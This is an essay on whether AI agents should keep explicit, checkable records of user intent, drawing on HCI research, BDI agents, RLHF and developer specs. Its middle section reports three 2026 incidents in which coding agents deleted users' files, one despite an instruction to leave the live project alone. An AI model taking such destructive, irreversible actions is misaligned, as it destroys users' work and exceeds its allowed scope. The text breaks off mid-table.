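# Should AI systems keep an explicit record of what the user wants?

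## What it means to represent a user's intent

In AI research, a user's intent is what a person wants an AI system to bring about, whether or not they have stated it in full. An instruction, which can be words or another signal such as a click or a gesture, usually expresses only part of that intent, so the system has to infer the rest. Researchers have worked on how a computer might do this since the 1970s, and the problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which act over many steps through tools such as file managers and payment services. Much of the current disagreement is about whether the system's interpretation of the intent should stay inside a trained model, where it shows only in what the system does, or be kept in a written record that people and programs can check.

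### Instruction, intent and record

Suppose a woman whose laptop has run out of space tells an assistant to delete the old photos. Her intent is to free up space and still have the family pictures somewhere. If the assistant erases the only copies, it follows her instruction but not her intent. Moving the pictures to an external drive would give her what she wants, even though she didn't ask for that. The difference between what a user means and what the system does is called the intent gap.

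*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of intent from the philosophy of mind. A desire or intention has conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever would have to be true in the world for it to be fulfilled. The paper uses "intent" to mean those conditions and not the attitude behind them, so the same intent can stem from a passing wish or a settled decision. This definition is practical because people can check the conditions without knowing the user's thoughts. If a woman wants to free up space on her laptop without losing her pictures, for example, anyone can check whether the laptop has free space and the pictures are still there.

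To choose an action, the system must interpret that condition in some way. An implicit representation exists only in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in its internal activity while it runs, so people can see it only through the model's behaviour. If the assistant takes "old" to mean more than five years old, the woman finds out only after it has deleted the files. An explicit representation is a record of the intent, separate from the process that chooses actions, that a person or a program can read, change and check. For the laptop, the record might have three lines: free 50 gigabytes, touch only the photo folder, and leave no picture without a second copy. She can correct any of these before the assistant starts, and a small program can block a deletion that would break the third.

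A common arrangement falls in between. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, often restates a request or writes out a plan before acting. It does this as ordinary text in its working context, the running text it takes in each time it produces its next words. A person can read that text and object to it. But the text is part of the input to the process that picks the actions, not separate from that process, and the next action may depart from it without triggering a warning.

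Such text can also lose its influence on the model. Ram and colleagues use the term "fading intent" for cases in which the intent survives only in the accumulated context of an interaction and newer material crowds it out. They contrast this with "reified intent", a lasting representation that users can handle directly. For example, Stylette turns a styling goal for a web page into a palette of properties and values that the user can inspect and apply. Their classification doesn't measure how quickly a plan fades in a present-day model, but it helps to place the middle case, a plan in the context window. That plan becomes an explicit representation once someone copies it, even word for word, to a place where it persists and where a person or a program can hold the model to it.

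The review also has a facet with the values "explicit" and "implicit", which describe how the user expresses the intent. A slider setting is explicit, and a rough sketch from which the system must infer an aim is implicit. The system can represent either kind of expression explicitly or implicitly. For example, it may infer a wish from a sketch and write it down for the user to correct, or it may take a plainly stated request and keep no record of it.

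### Three kinds of gap

What a record could contain depends on why the instruction left something out, and Ram and colleagues distinguish three cases.

Sometimes the user does not care about certain details, and any reasonable choice will do. The review calls such an intent *underconstrained*. For example, Sonora lets people build three-dimensional audio scenes by voice, and a user who asks for a sound may not say how loud it should be or where to place it. Sonora fills in defaults and lets the user change them.

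An intent is *underexpressed* when the user has an answer but has not given it. Gensors lets people describe conditions for a sensing system to detect. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to spell out the criteria, so Gensors also accepts example images. Other systems propose an interpretation and wait for the user to confirm it, because without asking, a wrong guess looks the same as a right one. Others offer a short list of options, which works only if the list includes the right answer.

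A user's intent is *indeterminate* when they have not yet worked out what they want. A designer who opens ImaginationVellum, a canvas for early visual ideas, may start with no fixed concept and arrange sketches and images to find one. The designer will accept some alternatives and reject others, but forms these preferences only as the alternatives appear.

A single request can involve details the user doesn't care about, preferences she hasn't stated, and preferences she hasn't yet formed. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to free up space on her full laptop. She doesn't care what order the files are deleted in. She wants to keep her wedding album but hasn't said so. She has no view on her four hundred near-identical beach photos, and won't until she sees them side by side. A record can note that the order doesn't matter, and it can include the album once someone mentions it, but it can only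 accurately list the beach photos as undecided.

The distinction also matters for clarifying questions, which a system asks to choose between readings of a request before it acts. Although the questions would look much the same on the screen, asking about the order wastes her time, asking about the album retrieves a fact, and asking about the beach shots helps create the preference being asked about.

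These categories describe what a design assumes about its users, because a published description of a system doesn't show what the users had in mind. Those assumptions can be wrong. For example, an assistant that treats the wedding album as a detail nobody cares about will apply a default to it, and the user will get no sign that there was a choice to make.

### How existing systems treat intent

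The three gaps come from a systematic review by Ram and colleagues. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for papers on interactive systems published in eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts of the 1,352 results and agreed to exclude 977. The team excluded another 182 after reading the remaining 375 in full, then added five relevant papers that the search had missed, for a total of 198. The two coders independently coded a sample of 50 and settled their disagreements. They then divided the rest between them, so most papers were each judged by only one coder.

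One paper's introduction states that systems rarely represent intent as something users can "inspect, revise, and reuse". Its later discussion makes a weaker claim. It grants that lasting representations of intent are already common, and that most of them let people store, look up or refine what they asked for. Users can still rarely apply a stored intent to other material, the way they might apply a saved filter to a new photograph. This weaker claim is the safer one to rely on. Both passages fit with a narrower observation that bears directly on written records: systems that infer what someone wants from their behaviour seldom put the inference where that person can correct it. The user then fixes one output after another while the misreading that caused the errors remains.

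The other main finding is that almost none of the systems distinguish desires from intentions, which involve more commitment. A person weighs a desire against other desires and may satisfy it in part or drop it. Once they form an intention, they have settled on what they will do and are reluctant to reconsider. Most of the systems simply act on whatever the user communicates. Examples of the distinction were so scarce that the paper describes what it would look like instead of reporting how anyone had built it. The paper suggests that a system might show a preview when an intention is likely but weakly held, and carry out the action when the intention is firm.

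Whether the user has decided on something is separate from how sure the system is about what she is thinking. An assistant could be quite certain, and right, that the woman is thinking about deleting everything from 2015, yet she may not have decided to do it. If the written record had no place for this difference, the system would treat her idea as an instruction.

Most designs also keep no record of who contributed what when a user and a system shape an intent together, and the paper warns that people may mistake a system's suggestion for their own idea. If the system drafted most of a written record, the user's approval of it is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

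The review's text describes these patterns with words such as "rarely" and "almost all" rather than percentages, so they show a tendency but not its exact size. They also come from systems described in research papers, which may differ from commercial products. The largest limit is that the review covers writing, coding and design, and excludes AI for monitoring, configuration and operational control. Its eleven venues included a human-robot interaction conference, and one system in the corpus, Geppetto, lets users edit a robot's motion parameters, but that is still a design task. The findings can't be assumed to apply to a robot that fetches and carries things on request.

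### Earlier systems that wrote intent down

Early dialogue programs represented what the user wanted as a logical formula. They relied on plan recognition, which *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) defines as inferring an agent's goals and plans from observations of its actions, and they treated utterances as actions. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) showed how a program could use rules to infer the plan from the words. Given the question "Do you have the salt?", the program infers that the speaker wants to know whether the hearer has the salt, then that the speaker wants the hearer to have it, and then, since having the salt is a precondition of passing it, that the speaker wants the hearer to pass it. Each step is a formula about what the hearer believes the speaker wants, and a set of heuristics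 rates how plausible the outcomes are. Perrault and Allen tested the program by having it simulate an information clerk at a railway station. Allen had studied transcripts from a real booth in Toronto. In a typical exchange that Blaylock repeats from them, a patron asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives both the time and the gate, presumably having understood that the patron means to board.

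Belief-desire-intention agents kept an explicit record of what the agent itself had decided to do. The design drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as elements of partial plans that guide further reasoning (Bratman 1987). Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, gave the agent separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of plans to use as recipes. Deliberation takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so an agent that has decided to buy a book should stop weighing that decision, filter out options that conflict with it, and leave for later whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specified that an agent may drop a goal roughly when it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. Rao and Georgeff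 (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. They argued that such a system needs a store of intentions because it would be too slow if it reconsidered everything at every step, and would miss changes in the wind if it never reconsidered. Because the record described the agent's commitments and not the user's, an agent could maintain it correctly and still pursue something its user had not meant.

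To recognise a user's plan, a system matched what the user said against plans that somebody had already written down. Blaylock explains that designers had to list every recipe for every goal the system would need to recognise. Blaylock also notes that most tests involved fewer than a hundred goals and that the running time of most methods grew exponentially. Allen himself gave up on the general method for live conversation. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (1996), he, Miller and colleagues judged it too slow for real-time use and instead used reasoning specific to one simple task, routing trains on a map.

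Larger libraries would not have solved the problem. Neal Lesh built libraries of up to 500,000 goals, but many were combinations of simpler ones, and Blaylock doubted that conversational goals would fit the same scheme. As Ram and colleagues point out, people can now use open-ended language to state outcomes, preferences and constraints that correspond to no predefined plan. The system often has nothing to match these against. Under the old design, a misunderstanding was a failed look-up that a better look-up could fix. But if someone asks for a website that feels calm, there is no entry to find, and a person who hasn't yet decided what calm looks like couldn't pick one out either.

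Language models can handle such requests because they need no library. They also need no formula for what the user wants, so the explicit record that older systems required is now optional. There are five main positions on whether to bring it back, and in what form. One holds that training alone can make models understand their users well enough, with no separate record. Another would have the system keep several readings of a request open and use further evidence from the user to choose between them. Advocates of specifications want people to state the required behaviour precisely enough for a program to check it. Others emphasise authorisation, and would let an agent act only under a mandate, a signed record of what the user has allowed it to do and within what limits. The last position is that intent takes shape during the work, so nobody could have recorded it in advance.

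## How the cost of a misunderstood request grows when the system acts

All five positions share the premise that a misreading does more damage when the system acts on it than when it only produces a reply. How much more damage it does depends on who can notice the error, how soon they notice, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it hurts people who never made the request. These factors change as systems go from writing replies to changing files, making objects and moving through a room.

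### From a reply to a movement

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe for four and gets one for forty. She sees the mistake as soon as she reads it and asks again. Nothing outside the conversation has changed. The exception is a reply she can't judge for herself, such as one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, because she may act on it.

An error in files or accounts can stay hidden for much longer. The woman with the full laptop may not look for her wedding album until her anniversary, months after the assistant deleted it. She can get it back only if a copy survives somewhere the assistant couldn't reach. A bank may return a mistaken payment after a week of phone calls, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. These errors often affect other people too, such as colleagues who share a folder.

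The user can check on screen how a manufactured object will look, but usually not how strong it will be. A weak part shows up only when someone uses the object, perhaps weeks later, and that person may not be the one who ordered it. The user can print another, but that won't recover the plastic and hours used on the first, or undo the injury if someone cut a hand on it.

A robot arm that swings the wrong way across a kitchen can hit or scald someone before the person who gave the instruction notices anything wrong. The injury can't be reversed the way a file can be restored to an earlier version. The injured person may be a child or a visitor who had no say in the request.

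This ranking is only rough, since a transfer to the wrong account can do far more harm than a robot dropping a sponge. The system's behaviour should depend on the size of the loss in each case, and a simple calculation shows how.

### When a system should ask first

Clarifying questions can prevent such losses, but they take up the user's time and attention. Whether to ask therefore depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the system's reading of the request is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. If the system acts without asking, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it pays c and then does the right thing. It should go ahead without asking only when

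(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

If we set c to 1, L measures damage in units of the bother of one question. If a wrong choice of font does 2 units of damage, the threshold is 0.5, and the system should go ahead whenever its reading is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake would overwrite a day's work and do 1,000 units of damage, the threshold is 0.999. If it would destroy the only copies of a family's photographs, and we put that damage at 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.999999. A system that reads requests correctly 99% of the time can choose the font without asking, but it should ask in the other two cases.

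In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used expected utility to analyze when a program should act and when it should ask. His program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting based on it, and chose between doing nothing, asking, and acting. Doing nothing was a sensible option because the user hadn't requested anything, so Horvitz's analysis has two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The formula above covers the simpler case in which the user has made a request and only its meaning is in doubt.

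The formula rests on several assumptions, the most important being that asking settles the matter. Often it doesn't, because the user may approve a summary without reading it or may not yet know what she wants, like the woman with four hundred near-identical beach photos. If the system still has a probability r of being wrong after she answers, the expected loss from asking is c + rL, and the confidence needed to act without asking drops to 1 − r − c/L. With a loss of 1,000,000 and r at 0.01, a system that is 99% sure expects to lose 10,000 if it acts and 10,001 if it asks first. Acting comes out ahead only because asking would not reduce the chance of error. A sensible system would instead look for a smaller, reversible step, such as moving the photos to a holding folder.

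The formula also requires a reliable value for p. A system that is confident in a wrong interpretation won't ask, and it is hard to verify from experience that p exceeds a very high threshold. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in a million requests, a tester would need to see about three million similar requests without an error. For the worst losses, the practical options are therefore to ask every time or to make the loss smaller.

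Making the loss smaller is often easier than making the model better at reading its user. If the photographs have a second copy and a wrong deletion causes 20 units of bother instead of 1,000,000, the confidence the model needs before acting without asking falls from 0.999999 to 0.95. The model can then reasonably do more without interrupting its user, even though it reads her no better than before.

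Finally, the formula adds up inconvenience and harm without regard to who bears them. The user has to answer the question, but someone else may be harmed if the system misunderstands the request. A user who could set the threshold might turn the questions off, which would be the wrong setting for a shared folder or kitchen.

### Many small choices

An agent makes many choices in one task, and most of them involve some interpretation of what the user wants. If it makes 50 such choices and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so roughly two tasks in five contain at least one mistake. To get the whole task right 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each choice right about 99.98% of the time.

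This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real errors tend to cluster. If every later choice depends on how the agent reads one word at the start, most tasks go perfectly and a few go wrong from beginning to end. An agent can also improve the odds by noticing a mistake and fixing it, if it can be fixed.

Compounding also affects whether and how the system should ask questions. Suppose each of the 50 choices would mean a loss of 1,000 if wrong, and the effort of answering a question counts as a loss of 1. If the system never asks, the expected loss is 500, since half a mistake is expected per task. Asking about each choice separately reduces the loss to 50. If the system instead lists all 50 readings, and checking the list takes the user as much effort as answering five questions, the loss is only 5. Being able to check many interpretations at once is one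 of the better arguments for a written record, but it works only if the user reads the list carefully. If she misses half of the errors, the expected loss is 255, and the fifty questions would have been the better choice, though tedious.

### Three file deletions in 2026

The losses in these calculations are hypothetical, but users of AI agents have reported real ones. Three main kinds of fault could have caused them, and the difference matters to this debate. A system can misread the wish and work towards something the user didn't want. It can misread the environment, so that it has the right aim but is wrong about what a file, folder or object is. Or it can cross a known limit, acting against a restriction that its own output shows it had registered.

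The largest of the three losses happened in September. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which he called the mirror.

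According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the agent then found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. By the developer's own analysis, the script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project.

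The run took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, so nobody watching could have stopped it in time to save much. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the project's local Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo mistakes. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. This is all his own account, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

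If the account is right, the agent misread the environment. It was trying to delete the old test copy, which was a reasonable step towards what the developer wanted, but it mistook links to the live files for part of that copy. A clarifying question would probably not have helped, because the developer would presumably have said yes if the agent had asked whether it could delete the old test copy.

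Writing the wish down would not have been enough either, since the developer had already stated the relevant limit. A program that enforced the limit might have saved the files, but only if it followed each path to its real location on the disk. The path of each deleted file began inside the mirror, so a program that only compared names would have allowed the deletion. Alternatively, the developer could have denied the agent permission to change the live folder.

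In August another user asked an agent for a routine backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent was running on Windows but using a Unix-style command line, which writes the location of the user's folders as "/c/Users/" instead of the usual "C:\Users\". The agent mistook this path for a backup it had put in the wrong place. To clean up, it ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command erased the user's whole profile folder, and by the user's account the agent replied, "Sorry, typo."

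Again the agent seems to have understood what the user wanted but misread the environment. But here a record could have been more useful, because the user had stated no limit. Most people who ask for a backup would agree at once that it shouldn't delete any existing files. If the record had included this limit, a small program could have enforced it by listing the files at the start and refusing to delete any of them. The program wouldn't need to know what a backup is for or which path format the command line uses, as long as it recognised the same file in either format.

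The third case is harder to classify. In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account. Claude found an incorrect page reference but failed to change the notes, and instead deleted the syllabus he was using that term and a year of class notes. It reported the deletion before he had noticed, said it had not yet tried to repair anything, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

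Claude probably didn't misread what the user wanted, since nobody would take a request to update page numbers as a wish to lose the syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes a message in which Claude blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". That doesn't establish the cause, because a model's explanation of its own mistake is more text from the same model, and these accounts don't include the commands it ran. Claude may have confused one folder with another or written a faulty command. Either would count as misreading the environment, but the evidence doesn't show whether either happened.

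A ban on deletions, enforced by a separate program, would have protected Baude's files whatever caused the deletion. But some programs save a document by writing a new file and removing the old one, and a strict ban would have blocked those edits too unless someone had written an exception.

None of the three accounts shows an agent that misread what its user wanted, and none clearly shows one that knowingly crossed a limit, so these deletions don't prove that agents misunderstand people. They are also weak evidence of how common each fault is, because a deleted folder is more likely to make the news than an assistant that sorts someone's files in a way she didn't want, which she may never notice. Two of the three reports also began as posts on Reddit, where people tend to share their most spectacular losses.

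The cases support a distinction between recording the user's goal and recording the user's limits. A statement of the goal helps when the system has misunderstood what the user wants, because the user can correct it before the system acts. It helps little when the system is wrong about the files or has registered a limit and exceeds it, since a model that ignores a restriction in its instructions can ignore the same restriction in a document. For those faults, the record has to contain limits, and something other than the model has to enforce them.

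Baude's experience also shows how much the size of the loss depends on factors outside the agent. He and the September developer both lost a large amount of work within a short time, but only one of them had a copy that survived the agent's deletions.

### Objects that look right and break

In fabrication, a user may inspect the result and still miss the error. Faraz Faruqi, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-workers study tools that restyle 3D models for printing. A user loads a design, such as a pen holder, and types a style, such as "brick", and the tool reshapes and recolours the surface to match. In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects an object's strength.

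The researchers took the 30 most popular designs from Thingiverse, a website where people share printable models, choosing ones that were strong enough to begin with. They applied six styles to each (brick, stone, cactus, realistic, crochet and green), producing 180 objects. They then simulated dropping each object 1.5 metres onto a hard surface, using finite element analysis, which divides an object into thousands of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. An object failed if the stress anywhere exceeded the yield strength (the stress beyond which a material no longer springs back to its original shape) of PLA, a common printing plastic.

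Only 46 of the 180 objects (25.55%) passed, and it was hard to guess which ones would. A pen holder in the brick style reached four times the stress the plastic could take, while the same pen holder in the green style survived because that style barely changed its shape. A phone stand in the brick style also survived because its walls were thicker. On a screen, both the brick pen holder and the brick phone stand would have looked successful to a user.

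In response, the team built MechStyle, which runs the stress simulation while the tool is still changing the shape. The restyling takes 200 small steps, each of which moves every point on the surface by less than 1% of the object's size. After a simulation, the system divides the stress at each point by a critical value, set cautiously at a fifth of the material's strength. Based on this ratio, it multiplies the point's next movement by a number between 0 and 1, so that weak areas change less.

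The team tried three ways of choosing that number. The linear version uses 1 − s, so a point halfway to the critical value moves half as far as the style would otherwise move it. The exponential version uses e^(−s/(1−s)), which gives 0.37 at the halfway point and almost zero at s = 0.9. The third version lets a point move freely until its stress reaches the highest level found anywhere in the original object, then freezes it.

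Simulating after every step would have been too slow. A restyling step took 2.67 seconds on average and a simulation 4.61 minutes, so a full run would have lasted more than fifteen hours. The team compared four simulation schedules. Two ran simulations at fixed times, either evenly spaced or concentrated near the start, when the shape changes most. The third ran a simulation once any point on the shape had moved by more than 10% of the local thickness. The fourth did the same, but ran it sooner if the movement was in a place already under stress.

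The experiment tested each of the 180 combinations of object and style with three ways of limiting movement and four schedules, for a total of 2,160 runs. Every version of the system did better than unguided restyling. The worst version produced structurally sound objects 80.2% of the time, and three versions reached 100%. Two of those three used the stress-sensitive schedule and were also among the fastest. The extra strength did not measurably worsen the objects' appearance, as judged by an automatic score of how well pictures of them matched the prompt.

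The result is impressive, but the system was optimizing for the same kind of test that the team later used to grade it. A score of 100% means that every object passed a simulated drop. Printed objects might still break on someone's desk, because the simulation leaves out the printing method and the printer's settings, both of which affect strength. The drop also stands in for all the other ways people use things. MIT News' *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* gives the example of a cactus-shaped wall hook for mugs, coats and backpacks. Such a hook has to carry a steady weight for months, and surviving a fall doesn't show that it can. The system also can't fix a design that was weak before the restyling began.

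Nearly everybody who prints a pen holder wants it to survive a fall, but nobody thinks to say so. Because the requirement MechStyle enforces is widely shared, engineers could write it once, as a number that a program can check, without asking any users. The requirement is explicit, but it doesn't record what a particular user wants. The system still has no information about whether a pen holder is for a desk or a toddler's bedroom.

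Some requirements depend on the person. *Shaping Realities* (Faruqi, Tian and colleagues, 2024) discusses a thumb splint, which has to be rigid enough to support healing. A user who restyles only the outside, and not the surface that touches the skin, might still end up with a splint that is too weak, because the two are connected. The paper also points out that the same shape can serve different purposes for different users, so a program can't work out what a part is for from its geometry alone.

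An expert would deal with this by specifying the forces the object must bear and where they fall. *MechStyle* acknowledges that most people who download a design can't do that, and suggests that a future system might estimate the forces from a video of the person using the original object. That would be closer to a record of what that person wants, but the system could again misread them, since it would have to infer from the video which of their habits the new object needs to support.

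### When the system moves

Physical movement changes the problem in ways that a larger L doesn't capture. A software agent can often draft its work, show it to the user, and make the change only when she approves. A robot can simulate a movement or show its planned path, but once it starts moving, each part of the movement takes effect as it happens.

Stopping to ask is not always safe. An assistant that pauses halfway through sorting a folder leaves it half-sorted, and a robot that pauses while tilting a kettle goes on pouring. Asking a question does little harm before the robot lifts the kettle but may be dangerous a second later. Doubts about the instruction are best raised at the start, but some arise only when the robot gets close enough to see that the cup is cracked.

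Even a perfect answer to a robot's question can go out of date. The user may agree that the robot should carry a pan across the kitchen, and a child may then run in front of it. The user could say what she wanted, but not whether the path would stay clear. The robot therefore needs to keep checking the room and to have limits on speed and force that apply whatever she said.

The clearest records of robots hurting people come from industry. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) counts 41 deaths. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Industrial robots of that period generally repeated programmed motions and did not interpret requests, so these deaths show how severe an accident can be but are almost no help in estimating how often a misread instruction would cause one.

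A better-known injury happened at a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022, when a robot arm gripped the finger of its seven-year-old opponent and broke it. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had moved too quickly, before the machine had finished its own move. Nobody's wishes had been misunderstood, so a written record of what the boy wanted would have made no difference, but a limit on the strength of the grip might have saved his finger.

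## The view that training is enough

People rarely write out terms before asking a colleague to tidy a shared folder. The colleague has tidied folders before, has a fair idea of which files matter, and asks when something looks odd. People who think training is enough believe that an AI system that has learned from enough examples can work the same way, and that a separate record of the user's intent would take up the user's time without improving the system's understanding of it. They can still want backups and restricted permissions, which might have saved the files in the 2026 deletions, but they doubt that anyone needs to write down what the user wants.

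### Learning intent from people's choices

A language model first learns to predict text, which alone doesn't make it do what people ask. If someone types a quiz question, a model with no further training may add five more, because web pages often continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers changed this in GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, by training it further on people's preferences. They called the result InstructGPT.

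The process starts with people writing good replies to sample requests, which the model learns to imitate. The model then produces several replies to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. It takes a request x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B comes out close to

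1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of people would choose A. In the last step the language model writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training changes the language model's weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives reply y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this step began, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, a language model trained without the penalty can drift towards strange replies that score well but that nobody would pick.

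A labeller reads a request, guesses what the sender wanted, and chooses the reply that fits best, but nobody records the guess. Training on many thousands of these choices shapes the model's weights. Labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a modest amount of human judgement improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

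The method has a weakness when people disagree about what a request means. Suppose 70% of labellers take "the old photos" to mean those over five years old, and 30% those over ten. The reward model learns to score the first reading higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the last step runs to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the first reading over the second by e^(0.85/β), which is roughly 4,800 when β is 0.1. The model then almost never acts on the second reading, although three in ten users meant it. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help those users. Serving them requires information about the particular person, which the model can get from her earlier messages, from the files, or by asking her.

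### What developers now train for

Developers have since become much more specific about how a model should read a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company has used the document in training since publishing it in January 2026. It tells Claude to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed.

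A request usually serves a further goal. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds, though not necessarily fix them. Users also have standards they might not mention even when asked about their goals, such as keeping the program in the same programming language. These standards are a good argument for training, because a record dictated by the user would leave them out, while a model trained on thousands of programming tasks can fill them in.

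Askell and Carlsmith also explain why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Rules don't cover every situation, and training on a narrow rule can have wide effects. In their example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. But they accept that clear rules make the most sense when errors are so serious that people need to predict and evaluate what the model will do. Deleting the only copies of a family's photographs seems to be an error of this kind.

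OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, takes a similar approach. It says the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and when a request is ambiguous it should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. This avoids trivial questions but favours the majority, as in the photo example. The rules are stricter for agents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the world. For instance, if a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead so that she can get them back.

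OpenAI also requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and the points at which the agent must stop for approval. The agent may not exceed this scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added these principles in September 2025. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no changes to them.

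OpenAI trains its models heavily to infer intent, but in these rules it still asks for part of that intent in writing, which fits poorly with the view that training is enough. It wants scopes kept in a semi-structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, and a space for free text, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit them. Every scope must also include a time after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one.

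### Training a model to ask

Ordinary preference training tends to discourage clarifying questions. A labeller comparing a direct answer with a question will usually choose the answer if it matches their own reading of the request, because the question leaves the job unfinished. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes "double-turn preferences", which are judgements of a reply based on the conversation it leads to. A simulated user answers the question, the model gives its final reply, and the preference depends on how that exchange turns out.

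Suppose 70% of users mean one thing by a request and 30% mean another, and the training score is the share of users who get what they wanted, minus 0.1 if the model asked a question. A direct answer scores 0.7, and a question followed by the right answer scores 0.9, so the model learns to ask. If 95% of users mean the same thing, a direct answer scores 0.95, so the model learns not to ask. The model therefore learns when to ask without anyone programming a threshold. In the paper's question-answering tests, this training did better than training on ordinary single-turn preferences and could teach a model to ask selectively.

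That is good evidence that asking can be learned. It is weaker evidence about agents, because misreading a factual question does about the same harm each time, while misreading "delete" can cause no loss or total loss. Developers would have to build the size of the loss into the training score. Simulated users also make asking easy because they have an answer ready, unlike the woman with four hundred beach photos.

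### The bitter lesson

The broadest argument for relying on training comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs designed around a human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from using more computation for search and learning.

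The hand-written plan libraries of early dialogue systems fit this pattern closely, since language models outperformed them without using any such library. A supporter of training would expect the same to happen to any record format that engineers design today. On this view, the format will only have fields for the kinds of wishes its designers thought of, and a better model will soon pick up on others.

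This is a strong reason not to make a system's understanding depend on a hand-built format. It is weaker as an argument against keeping any record, because Sutton's examples all came with a clear measure of success. A program can check who won a game of chess, and a researcher can compare a transcript with the words somebody spoke. In those cases, learning found better ways to reach a goal that people had already stated exactly. When an agent works for a user, the goal itself is uncertain, and the reward model that stands in for it is another estimate.

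The other problem is that Sutton was writing about where a system's abilities come from, while a record can be kept so that somebody else can check the result. Even when a chess program has taught itself all its strategy, a separate program still rejects illegal moves. A record also doesn't need hand-built categories, because a language model can write it in ordinary sentences that the user can edit.

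### Successive models on the same tests

If training is enough, newer models should do less damage than older ones. Developers publish some relevant figures in system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, compares how well four models avoid accidentally destroying a user's data. It also includes a harder test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long task without undoing the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

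| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
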